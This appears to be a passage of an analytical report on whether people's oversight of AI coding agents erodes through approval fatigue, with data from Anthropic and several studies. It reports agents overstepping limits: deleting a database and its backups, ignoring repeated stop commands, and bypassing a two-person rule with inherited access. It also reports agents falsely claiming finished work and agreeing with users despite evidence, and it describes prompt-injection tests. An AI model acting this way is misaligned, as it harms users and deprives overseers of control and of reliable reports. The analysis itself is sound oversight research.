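The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These very heavy users may have differed from the rest at the start.

The share of users who let an assistant act freely can rise with experience even if nobody changes settings. Suppose that, of 1,000 new users, 200 always let it act freely and 800 never do. If 20% of the first group and 7.5% of the second reach 750 sessions, 40 and 60 people remain, and the share who let it act freely has doubled from 20% to 40%. People who find permission prompts tedious could easily give up more often, so some of the observed rise probably comes from differences in who keeps using the assistant.

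Claude Code asked for permission unless the user told it not to, so some new users may also have wanted it to act more independently from the first day but taken a while to find the option. Anthropic acknowledges this. The company also has a stake in how the study is interpreted, since it sells the product and uses the study to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. Its data on which settings people used are more trustworthy than its explanation of why they chose them.

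Later data don't settle the question. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, an average of fewer than two sessions per person, which is too few to track individual habits. In the same analysis, average use was 20 hours a week. The nine regular highway drivers in the Volvo trial used Pilot Assist for a combined total of about 26 hours in a month. If habituation depends on hours of use, people using an AI assistant could habituate as much in days as drivers do in months.

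### Approving without reading

By the summer of 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show neglect, because a careful user would also approve nearly all the commands if nearly all of them were harmless.

In an experiment, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

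If people refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of all commands, their sensitivity (d′) is about 0.8. At that sensitivity, someone who refused a fifth of safe commands would still catch only about half of the dangerous ones. This estimate is crude because the two percentages come from different people, and because users refuse commands for reasons besides danger. But it suggests that most people's approvals carry very little information.

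The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the vigilance decrement, although someone clicking through prompts while pursuing another goal is also in a similar position to the busy pilots in the complacency experiments. Anthropic did not report whether testers recovered by their next session, information needed to test the on-ramp hypothesis.

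The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The company published the result while announcing a product that replaces the prompts, but a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that a moderate bias wouldn't change the conclusion.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

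Yet the same users rejected 39% of the plans the assistant presented for approval before it started work. They seem to engage with a single question that calls for their judgment, but approve requests without much thought when there are a hundred of them.

### Checking finished work

Besides approving commands, someone has to decide whether the result is right. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, wrong in two where it failed an automatic check, and wrong in two where the check missed the error. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

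Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond running the required check, such as trying an example of their own or asking the agent to look again. But the evidence they produced would have exposed the defect in only 35 tasks. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example showed nothing wrong, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have given a positive balance instead of zero.

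Unlike a driver looking at his phone, the participants were watching, but they still looked in the wrong places. Eye tracking didn't reliably distinguish those who found a defect from those who missed it, so an attention reminder like the ones in cars would probably do little for someone checking code.

Participants got better at checking after they learned of their failures. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first three tasks. The researchers then showed them which of their solutions had been wrong, and they fixed 18 of 35 in later tasks. Some of the gain may have come from practice.

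Seeing a failure affected participants only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second situation included just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the comparison suggestive. If it holds up, one success is enough to undo the caution that a failure produces, which would be much faster than trust recovered in Lee and Moray's simulated plant.

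### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues warn of approval fatigue and fading skills. They trace the problem to an irony the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, which is that the more a machine does, the less ready its operator is when it fails. AI agents make this worse by producing plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is right if it passes its tests. Because developers train models partly on human feedback, careless approvals could also affect the next model.

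The claims about shortcuts and fatigue are well supported. Trusting the automatic check is the same shortcut that misled participants in the Python study, and the fall from 17% to 5% directly measures approval fatigue.

There is much less evidence that using agents does lasting damage to people's oversight. If using agents made people worse at supervising them, those who used agents most should have missed more of the hidden defects. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and success, though with 36 participants they could have missed a modest one. The rising interruption rate among Claude Code's users is weak evidence against such a decline.

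Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. So if programmers lose their skills by delegating, their oversight should suffer. One of 12 people the team interviewed before the experiment said their coding skills were "getting rusty". Pilots have said the same for years, but most of the hand-flying skills that Casner's team tested were intact. Nobody has tested the same programmers before and after a year with an agent.

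### How trust changes with use

People become more comfortable handing work to an agent. In *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten people organised a series of seminars over two days with an agent that planned the schedule and wrote emails to simulated speakers. Their average rating of how much they relied on the agent rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7, though a survey answer like this is closer to a measure of trust than of reliance.

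Participants' comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8. Their comfort with letting it draft and send emails without approval was lower, rising from about 3 to 4.3, and it barely changed for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. Participants said they trusted the agent partly because it stopped and asked when its rules didn't cover a situation. Two organisers then used it for three real events and kept the right to approve everything it did.

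This looks like the specific trust that Lee and See recommended, because people were warier of irreversible actions. But the study was very small and covered only one kind of task. Long and colleagues also didn't compare people's trust with how often the agent made mistakes, so the study can't show whether the growth in trust was warranted.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) report a more worrying result in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They identified 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, then asked 73 experienced users to judge five each. People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it could happen but hadn't experienced it. They were also about 0.9 points more willing to delegate again. One participant had thrown away an agent's changes and redone the fix without it, but called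 the failure slightly serious and expected to keep delegating.

Drivers who had seen Autopilot misbehave trusted it less, so they seem to react differently from users of AI agents. The agents' users may have become numb to failure. They may also have learned that most failures are easy to fix, since those with experience tended to suggest practical remedies, such as rewriting the instructions or checking the output. A study of frequent users was also unlikely to include anyone who had given up on agents after a failure.

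Users also learn mainly from the failures they can see. Mittal and colleagues found that people thought the most severe kinds of failure were also the hardest to notice. Fifteen of 17 people had seen an agent agree with them despite contrary evidence, but only 5 of 17 knew of an agent bypassing a security control. Some of the others may have had this happen without noticing.

### How AI assistants compare with cars and aircraft

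| | Partially automated car | Airliner at cruising altitude | AI coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react | Often two or three seconds | Usually minutes | Days for faulty code, seconds for a deletion |
| Can the supervisor see an error? | Usually, if she is looking | Usually, on the instruments | Often only with the right test |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Not after a crash | Usually | Usually, but not a sent email or a deleted backup |
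| Failures that the supervisor notices | Rare | Very rare | Common |
| Required training | Driving licence | Professional training and regular tests | None |
| Who can remove the supervisor | The maker, within the law | The regulator | The user, her employer or the maker |

The time users have to check an AI assistant's work mostly counts against the hypothesis. A programmer can review an agent's code the next morning, so she can sensibly check a better system less often, as a pilot can in cruise but a driver cannot.

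Some of an agent's actions leave the user no time to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies 695 reported incidents, including one in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database and every backup in about nine seconds. In another, a user watched an agent deleting her email and repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued. It had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and shut it down. The paper covers only incidents that reached public databases, so it can't show how often this happens.

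Stepping in when needed is therefore a reasonable way to supervise edits to a file, but only a check beforehand helps against a deletion that takes nine seconds. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its models took for business customers and developers were irreversible. A user who had to approve only those would see fewer than one prompt per hundred actions on average, and might read them. Drivers can't supervise this way, because a car can't list its dangerous manoeuvres in advance.

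Hidden errors strengthen the hypothesis. A driver who looks up can usually see that the car is drifting, but a programmer can read the code and miss the fault. In one incident, more than 170 applications went into use with a login check that blocked the people it should have admitted and admitted those it should have blocked. An autopilot display can mislead a pilot, but AI agents also write confident summaries of their work, and these can be false. In about one in ten of the failures that Mittal's team found on Reddit, the agent had reported doing something it hadn't done.

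Users still see AI assistants fail often, which weakens the hypothesis for now. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt 9% of turns, and about a third of those interruptions are to correct the assistant or supply missing context, which comes to about one turn in 35. Users are regularly reminded of the agents' limits, as the quicker drivers in the Munich simulator were of their car's, but the reminders will become rarer as the models improve. The remaining failures could then be mostly hidden, and users would be in the same position as Krikorian in his nearly perfect car.

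Permission prompts give users another advantage over drivers. A programmer who refuses a command knows what the assistant was about to do, so her refusals record how it would have behaved alone, whereas a driver who grabs the wheel never finds out whether the car would have recovered. Supervised use is therefore better evidence about unsupervised use for AI assistants than for cars, as long as the programmer reads the prompts.

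Users' lack of training strengthens the hypothesis. Nobody needs a licence to supervise an agent, and agents let beginners produce code they can't check. Pilots supervise each other, and some companies similarly require two people to approve a change to a live system. Amazon had such a rule when its Kiro agent, asked to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule. The agent deleted and rebuilt part of a system, and one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened its reviews after the outage.

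### Two settings of one product

The biggest difference is that users of AI assistants can often switch between supervised and unsupervised use within the same product. For cars, it was hard to establish that trust in a supervised system carries over to an unsupervised one, because a robotaxi is a different vehicle. A Claude Code user who stops approving commands is using the same program as before, so whatever trust she built up while approving them still applies.

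This makes the path shorter but also easier to reverse. A user who regrets letting an agent act without approval can restore the prompts at once. An airline that had redesigned its cockpits and rosters around one pilot would find it much harder to return to two.

Employers and AI companies can also change the setting for users. Garner Health, a Claude Code customer, switched all 550 of its employees to auto mode, a setting without routine prompts. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans. In October it said it would extend this to most of its other apps. In auto mode, a separate automatic check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. Users can still watch, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, but neither is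 required.

Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that the check does better than people. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own settings, so other differences between them could explain the gap. The company also had a commercial reason, as it reports that business customers' staff who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

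This only partly fits the fourth premise. Like Google after its staff trial, Anthropic removed the human check because it had seen how badly people performed it, and there is no sign that it had grown too comfortable with its assistant. But inattentive supervision made the change easier in a way the on-ramp hypothesis leaves out, because an unsupervised system has a much lower standard to meet when its supervisors have stopped paying attention. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. The European study of smaller airline crews used a stricter test, comparing them with two competent, wakeful pilots.

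Willison, the developer who compared fading oversight of AI with the Challenger disaster, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in text that an agent reads. Anthropic hired a testing company to attack its latest models this way in auto mode, and all 720 attempts failed. However, the testers had tuned their attacks against an older model, and a real attacker can keep adjusting until something works. A user also can't learn much about that risk from her own trouble-free months, because an attack depends on someone choosing to target her.
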